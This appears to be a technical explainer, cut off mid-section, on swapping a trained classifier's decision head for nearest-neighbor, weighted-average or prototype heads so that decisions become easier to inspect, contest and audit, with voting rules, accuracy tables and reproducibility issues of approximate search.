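# Replacing a trained model's decision head at deployment to make its decisions easier to oversee

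## The encoder, the decision head and what counts as a swap

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "toxic" or "acceptable" for a comment. In a neural network classifier, the encoder turns the input into a list of numbers called its representation (also its embedding or deep features), and the decision head, a much smaller part, turns that list into a label. Engineers can replace the head of a trained network without changing the encoder, which is called a head swap. A swap can make decisions easier to oversee because the usual head is hard for a person to check, while some replacements base their decisions on things a person can inspect, such as similar past cases, a few chosen examples, or a short weighted list of features. The new head may be less accurate, and the encoder stays as opaque as it was.

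A model with encoder $f$ and head $g$ maps an input $x$ to the decision $g(f(x))$. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) writes an image classifier in this form, and *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) describes a "deep feature extractor" followed by a linear "decision layer". The split works because each layer of a deep network transforms the previous layer's output. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes how the representations become more abstract until a linear rule is enough to finish the task. The encoder therefore does most of the difficult processing, and the head can be simple.

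The engineer chooses where to divide the encoder from the decision head. Orhan (2018, *A Simple Cache Model for Image Recognition*) tried every layer of several networks as the source of representations and got the best results from layers close to the output, but not the output layer. The linear head in *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) uses summary vectors from the network's last four blocks, joined to an average over image patches.

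### The usual head and why people struggle to check it

Most classifiers end in a softmax head. For each class $j$ it holds a list of weights $w_j$, as long as the representation, and a constant $b_j$. It multiplies each number in the representation by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, $z_j = w_j \cdot f(x) + b_j$. Then it converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

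Softmax takes the exponential of each class's score, which makes every term positive, then divides each term by their sum so that the results add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model predicts the first class.

This arithmetic is easy to follow for one weight, but the number of weights makes it hard to follow for a whole head. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, produces 2,048 numbers per image. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, its head therefore has about two million weights, 2,048 for each label.

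A checker also can't rely on only the few features with the largest weights. When Wong and colleagues let a ResNet-50 head use only its ten highest-weighted features, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. A head that used everything except those ten still reached 55.2%. In a language model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, the top five features alone gave 53% accuracy, little better than chance, while the remaining features gave 91%. Credit companies explain decisions by listing their "principal reasons", and such a list would mislead for a head like this one. In the same study, paid online annotators saw five features of a class with their weights and picked which of three images the model would score highest for that class. They were right 35.6% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%. This is not very surprising, since they saw only five of 2,048 features, but a reviewer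 with a queue of cases is not going to study many more.

The probabilities are a weak guide too. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its record, so that about 80% of the labels it gives with probability 0.8 are right. Softmax heads can be badly calibrated, especially on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. In the formula, doubling every number in the representation also doubles the scores (leaving the constants aside), so 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0. The top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87, although the features are in the same proportions as before. An unusual input can therefore get a confident label just because it produces large numbers. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, and Papernot and McDaniel point out that networks often give the wrong label on the altered input more confidence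 than they gave the right label on the original. They also note that an even split between two labels can mean that the input is ambiguous or that it is unlike anything in training, and it is impossible to tell which from the probabilities alone.

Many replacement heads drop the weighted sum and measure how close two representations are. A common measure is cosine distance,

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

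which is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they stand at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Length cancels out, so doubling a representation changes nothing. That doesn't make the distances meaningful, however. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, observe that deciding what counts as "near" means choosing a space of features and a distance within it, and that a poor choice can make prediction impossible. After a head swap, the encoder has already made most of that choice. In *GraphNNK* (2026), which classifies graphs, a neighbor-based head generally did worse than a linear one on the encoder's last training snapshot, a result the paper attributes to the head's sensitivity to the quality and stability of the representations.

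### What oversight asks of a decision

Three properties matter for oversight. A decision is inspectable if a person can see what determined it and use that to judge whether it is right. Both the reviewer who must approve a single case and the auditor who later checks thousands need this. A decision is contestable if a person can challenge its grounds and have it changed when the challenge succeeds. The affected person, such as someone whose comment a filter has removed, needs this most. A system can abstain if it can return no decision and pass the case to a person or another system. The system then doesn't have to guess about the affected person's case, and the reviewer receives the cases where human judgment is worth the time.

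A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a bank might show an applicant every reason for a refusal but have no procedure for hearing an objection.

### The definition

A head swap replaces $g$ with a new head $g'$, so that the deployed system computes $g'(f(x))$, on three conditions:

1. The encoder is frozen: every weight in $f$ keeps the value it had.
2. The new head receives the representation and not the raw input, though it may also hold stored material, such as past cases with their labels.
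3. The output of $g'$ is the decision, and the old head plays no part in it.

The definition does not require $g'$ to be transparent. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) compares a linear layer, a support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples) and a prototype head. Any of the three would count as a swap on a frozen encoder. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given $g'$ makes decisions easier to oversee, and freezing the encoder helps isolate the head's effect. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) holds the encoder and dataset fixed while retraining heads from different random starting points, so any differences in the results must come from the heads.

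Some popular encoders, such as DINOv2, learn from images without labels and never had a head for the task at hand. Engineers usually add a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen representations. For these encoders, a "swap" means using some other head instead of the usual probe.

### Six cases

A vote among nearest neighbors is the plainest swap. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, run a labeled image collection through a frozen encoder and store each representation with its label. To classify a new image they find the stored images at the smallest cosine distance and let them vote. Close relatives of this method can fail the third condition. Orhan built a similar memory, then mixed its probabilities with those of the softmax head:

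$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{net}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{mem}}$$

This is a swap only at $\lambda = 1$; below that, the old head still contributes to every decision, and the stored cases account for only part of it. On ImageNet the mixture reduced a ResNet-50's error from 31.0% to 30.4%, while the memory alone raised it to 41.2%, so the mixture's accuracy should not be taken as the accuracy of a swap. (The memory-only version was at some disadvantage, since Orhan picked the layers to suit the mixture.) The old head can also affect decisions through the labels in the memory. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018), which applies Papernot and McDaniel's neighbor search to text, labels the stored cases with the model's own predictions. That meets the definition of a swap, but a reviewer would be wrong to read those labels as human annotators' verdicts.

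Replacing the head counts as a swap even if the new head has to be trained. Wong and colleagues fit a new linear layer to a trained network's representations, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero and leaves about 20 features per ImageNet class. This is a swap because the encoder does not change and the new layer makes the decisions. Listing the old head's 20 largest weights for each class would not be a swap, because the other two thousand would still affect the score.

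The best-known prototype network falls just outside the definition because its training changes the encoder. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) add two layers to a pretrained image network, then adjust the network's weights and a set of prototypes together so that patches of training images gather around prototypes of their own class. The finished classifier decides by comparison with prototypes, but earlier tests of the encoder no longer apply, and a change in accuracy could come from the encoder or the decision head. Of the ten prototype models that Janusz and colleagues compare, four, including their own, leave the pretrained network unchanged.

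There can still be good reasons to retrain the encoder. Khan and colleagues use a prototype head's guarantee that the label cannot change unless the representation moves by more than some distance $\epsilon$, which anyone can compute from the prototypes. But an ordinary encoder can turn a tiny change in the image into a huge change in the representation. If the encoder stretches distances near an input by at most a factor $L$, the label will not change when the input changes by less than $\epsilon/L$. Khan and colleagues keep $L$ small by training the encoder with a penalty on stretching, but a strict swap does not allow the encoder to be retrained.

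*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019) pairs a neural network with a second system that retrieves similar past cases to show alongside the network's decisions. The second system draws on the same dataset and uses feature weights taken from the network. The user could see the same screen as with a nearest-neighbor head, but this is not a swap because the original network still makes the decision. One can tell the two apart by deleting the displayed cases from the memory and running the input again, since the decision can change only if the head was swapped. An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the decision. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction between explanations fitted to a network afterwards and explanations that the network uses in classifying.

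A monitoring probe also fails the third condition. Suppose an engineer trains a linear probe on a content filter's representations to flag comments that mention a religion. The probe takes the same representation as the head, but the head still decides what to remove. If the probe's alarm automatically stops a decision, the system can now abstain, but the decisions that get through are made on the same grounds as before. If the engineer removes the old head and lets a probe choose the label, that probe becomes the new head.

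Retrieved text is the case most likely to be confused with a swap, because it also brings stored material into a decision. A language model with retrieval looks up relevant documents and adds them to its prompt. This changes $x$ but leaves the model's weights, including its output layer, the same. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, class this as adaptation through context. They also prove that in a simple setting (squared loss, linear heads, fixed features) adapting a model's parameters and adapting it through context are mathematically equivalent. Even where the two approaches can compute the same things, they differ in what a person can check. Geirhos and colleagues also gave the 50 nearest neighbors and their labels to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and asked it to label the image. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 88.5%, against 69.6% with the image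 alone, so the neighbors clearly affected its answers. A reviewer can work out how much each neighbor counted in the vote, but has no such record of how Gemini used them.

### Where the idea comes from

Deciding by resemblance to stored cases is much older than neural networks. Chen and Shah find the idea in the *Book of Optics*, where Alhazen used it in the early 11th century to explain how people recognize objects. Fix and Hodges began the mathematical analysis of the method in 1951. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved that, given unlimited data, its error rate is at most twice the lowest achievable.

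Psychologists reached a similar rule from another direction. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify a new thing by retrieving remembered examples, with no summary of the category entering into it. The evidence for category $j$ is the summed similarity to its stored examples, divided by the summed similarity to all stored examples:

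$$E_j(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in j} s(x, x_i)}{\sum_{i} s(x, x_i)}$$

This is an exemplar theory. Its rival, prototype theory, has people compare the new thing with an average or central member of each category.

*Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (Aha, Kibler and Albert, 1991) cites these exemplar models as an inspiration for instance-based learning, in which a program predicts from stored cases without building rules or decision trees. It also repeats known complaints about such methods: they need a lot of computation, noise and irrelevant attributes make them less accurate, and their performance depends heavily on the choice of similarity function. The last problem made them nearly unusable for photographs, because two pictures of the same bird can differ in nearly every pixel.

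Trained encoders supplied the missing similarity function. The idea of comparing cases by a network's internal representations predates deep learning, and Papernot and McDaniel credit it to Caruana and colleagues. Interest in it revived in 2018, when Papernot and McDaniel's paper, Orhan's memory and Chen and colleagues' prototype network appeared within a few months of each other. Orhan borrowed the memory's design from language modeling, but its formula for probabilities is Medin and Schaffer's rule, with similarity measured between representations.

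Psychologists have since tested their exemplar and prototype models on deep-network representations. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) collected 511,400 human judgments of 10,000 small photographs and tried to predict them with both kinds of model. Laboratory studies with simple shapes had mostly favored exemplar models. On the photographs, the two did about equally well, and the choice of representation mattered far more than the choice of model.

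## Nearest-neighbor heads: deciding by a vote of similar cases

A nearest-neighbor head has nothing to train. An engineer needs only a frozen encoder, a collection of labeled cases and a rule for combining labels. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run every labeled case through the encoder.
2. Store each representation with its label. This collection is the memory.
3. When a new input (the query) arrives, run it through the same encoder.
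4. Measure the distance from the query to the stored representations and keep the $k$ closest cases, its neighbors.
5. Give each neighbor a weight, and add up the weights for each label.
6. Return the label with the largest total.

In symbols, if neighbor $i$ has label $y_i$ and weight $w_i$, the decision is

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$ is 1 if the neighbor has label $c$ and 0 otherwise.

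Steps 1 and 2 happen once, and the memory can be fairly small. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026), which identifies plant species, stores 1.4 million images as lists of 1,024 numbers and compares each query with all of them. At four bytes per number, the lists take up about 5.7 gigabytes. The memory that Geirhos and colleagues use contains no images. People can't read such lists, so a system they are meant to check also has to record which image each entry came from.

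If $k$ is 1, the head outputs the label of the closest case. With the large DINOv2 encoder, this gives 81.1% accuracy on ImageNet. To see whether more neighbors could help, Geirhos and colleagues measured how often each neighbor's label is right, from the closest to the hundredth. This rate falls smoothly with distance, but even the hundredth neighbor's label is right more often than chance. More distant neighbors therefore hold some information, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give them.

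### Four voting rules

Geirhos and colleagues compare four ways of setting the weights. In the table, $d_i$ is the cosine distance from the query to its $i$-th nearest neighbor, and the accuracies are for the large DINOv2 encoder on ImageNet.

| Rule | Weight of neighbor $i$ | Accuracy, 10 neighbors | Accuracy, 100 neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | $1$ | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| Distance | $e^{-d_i}$ | 83.3% | 81.5% |
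| Softmax | $e^{-d_i/0.07}$ | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| Rank | $1/(2+i)$ | 83.5% | 83.3% |

Softmax voting is separate from the softmax head, though it uses the same formula. Researchers often write its weight as $e^{s_i/0.07}$, where $s_i = 1 - d_i$ is the cosine similarity, as *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) does for a vote of 20 neighbors. Using $s_i$ instead of $-d_i$ multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the decision stays the same.

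Plurality, distance and softmax voting are the same rule with different temperatures. Each gives a neighbor at distance $d_i$ the weight $e^{-d_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. A lower temperature concentrates the weight on the closest cases. Distance voting sets $\tau$ to 1, softmax voting usually sets it to 0.07, and plurality voting is the limit as $\tau$ goes to infinity. The value 0.07 comes from earlier papers and, according to one of them, was not tuned, although Geirhos and colleagues found that other values did worse.

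Under all three of these rules, accuracy falls as more neighbors join the vote, even though the head has more information. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the rules being "overconfident in distant neighbors". Suppose the closest case lies at distance 0.2 and the hundredth at 0.4. Distance voting gives the hundredth 82% as much weight as the closest, although its label is much less likely to be right, so ninety distant neighbors can outvote ten close ones. Softmax voting gives the hundredth case about 6% as much weight as the closest, which is why its accuracy falls less. Plurality voting also puts rare classes at a disadvantage, because a class with only eight cases in memory can never get more than eight votes out of a hundred.

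Rank voting weights neighbors only by their order of closeness, ignoring the distances themselves. With 100 neighbors, the closest ten hold 43% of the total weight, compared with 10% under plurality voting, so accuracy barely changes as more neighbors are added. With CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, it rises slightly, from 79.3% with ten neighbors to 79.7% with a hundred. However, rank voting treats a query with very close neighbors exactly like one whose nearest neighbors are all far away.

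### The same neighbors can give different decisions

With ten neighbors, the four rules differ by only 0.3 points of accuracy, which might suggest that the choice hardly matters. It can matter a lot for a single case. Suppose a query has five neighbors with labels A, A, B, B, B, from closest to farthest. Plurality voting returns B, by three votes to two. Rank voting returns A:

$$A: \tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.58 \qquad\qquad B: \tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{7} \approx 0.51$$

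Under distance and softmax voting, the answer depends on how much farther away the B cases are. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two A cases are at the same distance and the three B cases are all farther away by the same gap. A wins if $2 > 3e^{-\text{gap}/\tau}$, so the gap must exceed $\tau \ln 1.5$. This threshold is 0.41 for distance voting and 0.028 for softmax voting. With a gap of 0.1, distance voting therefore returns B and softmax voting returns A.

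The choice of constants can also change the decision. Someone had to choose the 2 in $1/(2+i)$, although Geirhos and colleagues call rank voting parameter-free. If it were 4, the totals would be 0.37 for A and 0.38 for B, and the decision would flip to B. Under plurality voting, reducing $k$ from five to two would flip the decision to A, since both remaining neighbors have label A.

Saying that the neighbors decided therefore doesn't fully explain a decision, and researchers have not settled on one voting rule. *DINO-KNN* (2026), which labels small patches of an image, weights each neighbor by the inverse of its distance, $1/d_i$, so a stored patch almost identical to the query can outweigh all the others. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) used only one neighbor because more did not help. When it tested more, it broke ties in favor of the label with the closest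 case. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) tries five values of $k$ between 5 and 100 on ImageNet and reports the best result.

Picking the value with the best average accuracy is sensible, but the operator should fix the rule, $k$ and the constants before any disputed case arises. An operator who chose them afterwards could often get either label from the same five neighbors. When people will check decisions one at a time, plurality voting with about ten neighbors looks like a good default. It loses 0.3 points of accuracy, but a reviewer can verify the result by counting votes, provided the rule for ties is fixed.

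### Heads in which every stored case has a weight

A vote among $k$ neighbors changes abruptly when one case replaces another among the nearest $k$. This makes it awkward to train an encoder through the vote, because training relies on small changes in the encoder causing small changes in the output. One solution is to let every stored case vote, with a weight that shrinks smoothly with distance.

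Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, remove the softmax from an ordinary network and compute the probability of each label as

$$P(y=c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-\|h-h_i\|^2/(2\sigma)}$$

Here $h$ is the query's representation, $h_i$ is that of stored case $i$, and the sums run over the whole memory. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights shrink with distance. The formula is closely related to softmax voting. If every representation had length 1, the squared distance would be twice the cosine distance, and the formula would be softmax voting with temperature $\sigma$ and every stored case as a neighbor.

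Card and colleagues fix $\sigma$ at ½ and train the encoder to suit it. During training, they predict each case's label from the other cases in its batch, because comparing it with the entire memory would be too slow. An epoch, or one pass through the training data, takes about 50% longer than with a softmax head. On eight of nine datasets of tables, images and text, accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of that of a softmax network of the same size. On the ninth, where the task is to predict forest cover from map data, accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 77.4% for the softmax network. Calibration was slightly better on four datasets and slightly worse on five.

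The weights can show a reviewer how well the memory supports a decision. One test query was a question title from the programming site Stack Overflow, "save data from editable division", whose correct label is Ajax. The closest stored titles were about Matlab, Apache and Excel, with weights of 0.21, 0.13 and 0.13 on a scale where an identical representation would get 1. For an easy question about Drupal, the top three weights were all 0.994. (Card and colleagues also use the total weight to detect inputs unlike anything in the memory.)

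However, a complete explanation now includes every stored case, and nobody can read thousands of them. Card and colleagues tested how often the closest few cases give the same label as the full sum. With ten cases, the labels matched 98% of the time on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 90% on Amazon reviews, 85% on Stack Overflow titles and 77% on forest cover. For about one in seven Stack Overflow decisions, a reviewer shown ten cases would see evidence for a different label from the one chosen. A vote among ten neighbors uses only those ten cases, so the reviewer would see all the evidence behind it.

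### The Nadaraya-Watson head

Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, use nearly the same formula. They name the head after the statisticians Nadaraya and Watson, who each published the underlying method in 1964. It calls the stored cases the support set $\mathcal{S}$ and predicts

$$p(x,\mathcal{S}) = \sum_{i} w_i\,\vec{y}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\|f(x)-f(x_j)\|/\tau}}$$

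The vector $\vec{y}_i$ has a 1 in the position of case $i$'s label and 0 everywhere else, so the result is a list of probabilities, one per label. The main difference from Card and colleagues' version is that the distance is not squared.

Wang and Sabuncu trained each network from scratch, once with this head and once with the usual one. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a small image network, using the full training set as the support set. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

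| Dataset | Error, usual head | Error, Nadaraya-Watson | Calibration error, usual head | Calibration error, Nadaraya-Watson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (varied objects) | 26.9 | 27.6 | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Bird species | 49.8 | 47.0 | 20.2 | 3.3 |
| Dog breeds | 37.4 | 38.1 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| Flower species | 47.0 | 43.0 | 22.3 | 19.1 |
| Aircraft models | 49.4 | 39.9 | 24.6 | 9.2 |

The error rates are high partly because the training sets are small, with only 5,794 images for 200 kinds of bird. The Nadaraya-Watson head does best on small sets like these, where the classes also look alike. Calibration alone is a weak reason to change the head, because a much simpler fix, temperature scaling, gets most of the same benefit. It keeps the usual head and divides its scores by one number, chosen on held-out data. This reduced the usual head's calibration error to 2.7% on birds and 4.4% on aircraft.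 The Nadaraya-Watson head, also temperature-scaled and using a smaller support set, reached 2.5% and 5.2%.

Using the whole training set is slow. On birds, a prediction took 7.8 milliseconds, compared with 4.0 for the usual head, and the gap grows as more examples are stored. Wang and Sabuncu shrink the support set by grouping each class's representations into clusters and keeping only the cluster centers. With one center per class, a prediction took 4.05 milliseconds and the error on birds was 46.6%, about the same as with the whole training set. But each center averages the representations of many images, so a reviewer has no real image to look at. Replacing each center with the real image nearest to it provides one, but raises the error to 47.8%. Choosing one image per class at random gives an error of 51.5%.

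Wang and Sabuncu suggest deciding with the cluster centers and switching to the full memory when someone wants to understand a doubtful case. This saves time, but the explanation is not strictly faithful, because the cases the reviewer sees did not produce the decision. The two support sets have similar overall error rates but can disagree about a particular image. A safer version would make the full-memory result the official decision whenever a person reviews the case.

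They also measure whether a stored case helped or hurt a prediction. A case's "support influence" is the change in the prediction's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label) when that case is removed. Suppose the true label has probability 0.6 and a stored case has weight 0.2. If the case has the true label, removing it lowers the probability to $(0.6-0.2)/(1-0.2)=0.5$, so the influence is $\ln(0.6/0.5)\approx 0.18$, which means the case helped. If it has another label, removing it raises the probability to $0.6/0.8=0.75$, so the influence is about $-0.22$, which means the case hurt.

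The calculation needs no retraining or approximation, an advantage over methods that estimate how a training case affected an ordinary network's parameters. But it requires the true label, so it can help an auditor study known errors but not a reviewer deciding a live case. Wang and Sabuncu also prove that, within the cases that have the right label and within those that have the wrong one, it ranks cases in the same order as their weights. An auditor who already has the weights and the true label learns little more about which cases mattered most. For one Barbeton daisy that the network labeled a sunflower, the stored images with the largest weights were also the most harmful. The network seems to have relied on color and shape, which the two flowers share.

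### Which heads fit a finished model

The four voting rules work on any frozen encoder. *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that nearest-neighbor votes using pretrained representations are competitive with a standard linear classifier and sometimes beat it.

The two smooth formulas can also go on a frozen encoder, since the only thing to set is $\sigma$ or $\tau$. But the results above come from encoders trained together with these heads, so they do not show how well a swap would work. Card and colleagues could reasonably fix $\sigma$ at ½ because training could adjust the representations to it. With a frozen encoder, the engineer would have to tune the constant instead. The neighbors may also be worse. Wang and Sabuncu measured how many of the ten training images closest to each query had the query's label. The share was lower in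 a network trained with the usual head than in one trained with their own head, which they attribute to the usual training not requiring images of the same class to lie close together.

### Learning how much each case counts

In the heads so far, two stored cases at the same distance have the same weight. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, drop this restriction. Their model, NN-kNN, learns three things about each stored case:

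- **Feature weights**, which set how much each number in the representation counts toward the distance from that case.
- **A range**, beyond which the case has almost no effect on a query.
- **A case weight**, which sets how strongly the case supports its label once a query is within range.

The model adds up the support for each label and picks the label with the largest total. It has no fixed $k$, so a query far from all the cases activates few of them, whereas an ordinary vote would still use $k$ neighbors, however distant.

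The learned feature weights help most when some features are irrelevant. Ye and colleagues built an artificial dataset with two features, only one of which matters in any given region. NN-kNN got up to 93% of cases right, compared with 67% for a standard neural network. On CIFAR-10, with the encoder and head trained together, it reached 68.8%, almost the same as the 68.9% of a network with the usual head. (Both figures may be slightly flattering, because Ye and colleagues used test accuracy to decide when to stop training.)

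On frozen image encoders, however, the learned version was less accurate than a plain vote. On CIFAR-10 it scored 58.5%, while ordinary nearest neighbors scored 64.7% on the same encoder. On photographs of house numbers, it scored 75.0% against 86.9%. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, meaning that the head learned quirks of its training cases. They also note that NN-kNN consulted a sample of only 500 stored cases for each query, while the plain vote used all of them. On movie reviews the learned version was better by about one point or less, so the problem may not affect every kind of data. On this evidence, the plain vote is the better choice for an image encoder that must stay frozen.

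NN-kNN is also harder to inspect. A case can have a large effect because it closely resembles the query or because it has an unusually wide range, and a reviewer may want to know which. The displayed cases can also mislead. For the sentence "I loved looking at this movie", the model correctly predicted "positive", but the two cases that Ye and colleagues show for it are labeled "very positive" and "negative". Neither has the predicted label, so the support must have come from cases that the explanation leaves out. Nobody can reconstruct a decision later, either, unless the system records which 500 cases it sampled. Ye and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations help people.

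### Approximate search and exact reproducibility

Step 4 of the procedure finds the $k$ closest stored cases. An exact search compares the query with every stored case, which is practical for up to about a million cases. For memories of up to a billion images, Geirhos and colleagues use an approximate search, which examines only part of the memory and can miss some of the true neighbors. *The Faiss Library* (2024), which describes a widely used software package for such searches, separates the role of the encoder from that of the index, the structure that organizes the memory for searching. The encoder has to make distances meaningful for the task, and the index has to match the results of an exact search as closely as possible.

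One popular index is HNSW, short for hierarchical navigable small world. It links each stored representation to a small number of others, often 16. A search starts at one case and follows links toward cases closer to the query, keeping a short list of the best candidates. The search's recall is the share of the true $k$ nearest neighbors that it finds.

Recall depends partly on the order in which the engineer loads the cases. In *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall*, Elliott and Clark (2024) kept the settings at typical defaults and changed only this order. Recall fell by as much as 12.8 percentage points in their most extreme arrangement. When they loaded product images one category at a time, recall varied by up to 8 points depending on the order of the categories. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026)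 explains that the theory behind HNSW assumes a random order, while a common implementation uses the order it receives. Shuffling the cases first improved accuracy at finding the ten nearest neighbors by 1.98 points on one dataset and by 0.12 on another that was already in no particular order. Labeled collections often come sorted by class, so engineers should shuffle them before loading.

Missing one neighbor can change a decision. In the A, A, B, B, B example under rank voting, suppose the search misses the closest A. The other four neighbors each move up one place, and B wins by 0.62 to at most 0.48, whatever label the new fifth neighbor has.

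Sato (2026), in *Exact and Deterministic Patch Descriptor Retrieval via Hierarchical Normalization*, argues that approximate indexes can return different neighbors for the same query from one run to the next, and calls this a liability for safety auditing. The problem seems manageable in practice. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, built several kinds of index, including HNSW, five times each for a text search system, with fixed random seeds and stored representations. Every run returned identical results, even when they split the search across four machines.

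Changes to the memory had a much bigger effect. After Wang, Tallent and colleagues added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920, roughly 20% of the original top 50 results dropped out. This was probably due to the new documents rather than to approximate search, since they made up 20% of the enlarged collection and an exact search should have displaced about as many results. The neighbors that any nearest-neighbor head retrieves will change in this way as its memory grows. Changing the number format of the representations also shifted them slightly, which could change the decision when two labels are nearly tied.

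Sato offers a faster exact search. It splits each representation into a short part and a long part, and limits how much the long part can add to the similarity. The search can then rule out most stored cases using only the short part. With the recommended settings, it was 7.2 times as fast as a full comparison on one set of image patches. But the method changes how the encoder scales its output and relies on retraining it to concentrate information in the short part. Without retraining, the search compared 9.2% of cases in full instead of 1.1%. Even with retraining, the rate of false matches on a second set of images rose from 2.0% to 4.6%.

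A simpler option for a team that can't change its encoder is to log the neighbors, their labels and their distances with every decision. An auditor can then recompute the vote exactly, even if the memory has since changed. To check whether the search missed any closer neighbors, the auditor also needs a copy of the memory from the time of the decision. The auditor can run this exact search on just the disputed cases.

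## Prototype heads: deciding by comparison with a few chosen examples

A prototype head needs much less record-keeping than a neighbor vote, because it compares every input with the same small set of reference points, its prototypes. The set is fixed before deployment, so a reviewer can look through all of it once. Nobody has to search a memory of a million cases to find out which ones counted. The head scores the input's similarity to each prototype and takes a weighted sum:

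$$z_c = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{c,j}\; s(f(x), p_j)$$

Here $p_j$ is a prototype, $s$ is the similarity score, and $W_{c,j}$ is how much similarity to prototype $j$ counts for or against label $c$. The head chooses the label with the largest total.

A prototype contributes to every decision, and its weight can be negative, so resembling a sparrow can count against "wren". In a neighbor vote, a stored case counts only when it is among the $k$ closest, and it can only support its own label. With four prototypes, a person can check the whole sum by hand. The drawback is that a few prototypes are less likely than a large memory to include a close match for an unusual input, so the head may have to rely on a poor match.

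### ProtoPNet

The design comes from ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* and which compares parts of images. The encoder produces a grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image, and each prototype stands for a part typical of one class, such as the red head of a woodpecker. For each prototype, the prototype layer measures the distance to every patch, converts the distances to similarities and keeps the highest one. A bird can therefore match the "red head" prototype wherever its head appears in the picture.

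Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, give the similarity function as

$$s = \log\!\left(\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between patch and prototype, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2. A squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 10 scores only 0.10. One very close match therefore outweighs a lot of vague ones.

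During training, a prototype is a list of numbers that the training process adjusts. A clustering term in the training objective pulls prototypes toward training examples with the same label, and a separation term pushes them away from examples with other labels. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reuses both terms. Prototypes trained this way still don't correspond to any actual image, which was also the problem with cluster centers in the Nadaraya-Watson head. ProtoPNet solves this with a projection step that replaces each prototype with the representation of the nearest training patch, so a reviewer can look at the patch to see what the prototype is. Projection can change some decisions because it moves the prototypes, but it moves them less if the clustering term has already brought them close to real patches.

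ProtoPNet trains the encoder along with the prototypes, so it is not a head swap.

### Prototype-Wrapper Networks

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduces the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), a method for using prototypes with a policy's frozen encoder. A policy is a model that repeatedly chooses actions, for example by turning each frame of a driving game into steering and braking. It usually learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow.

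The original policy computes its action as $W f(s) + b$, where $s$ is the current state of the game and $f$ is the encoder. PW-Net keeps $f$, throws away $W$ and $b$, and builds a new head:

1. People choose reference situations for each action. The documentation for the code, which Ecosyste.ms lists as *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, gives four for driving: a left turn, a right turn, accelerating and braking.
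2. The frozen encoder turns the current state into a representation $z$.
3. For each action $i$ and prototype $j$, a small trained layer $h_{i,j}$ projects $z$ into a new space, giving $z_{i,j}$.
4. ProtoPNet's similarity function compares $z_{i,j}$ with the prototype $p_{i,j}$, the reference situation's position in that space.
5. The head adds up the similarities, using weights $W'$ that people also set by hand:

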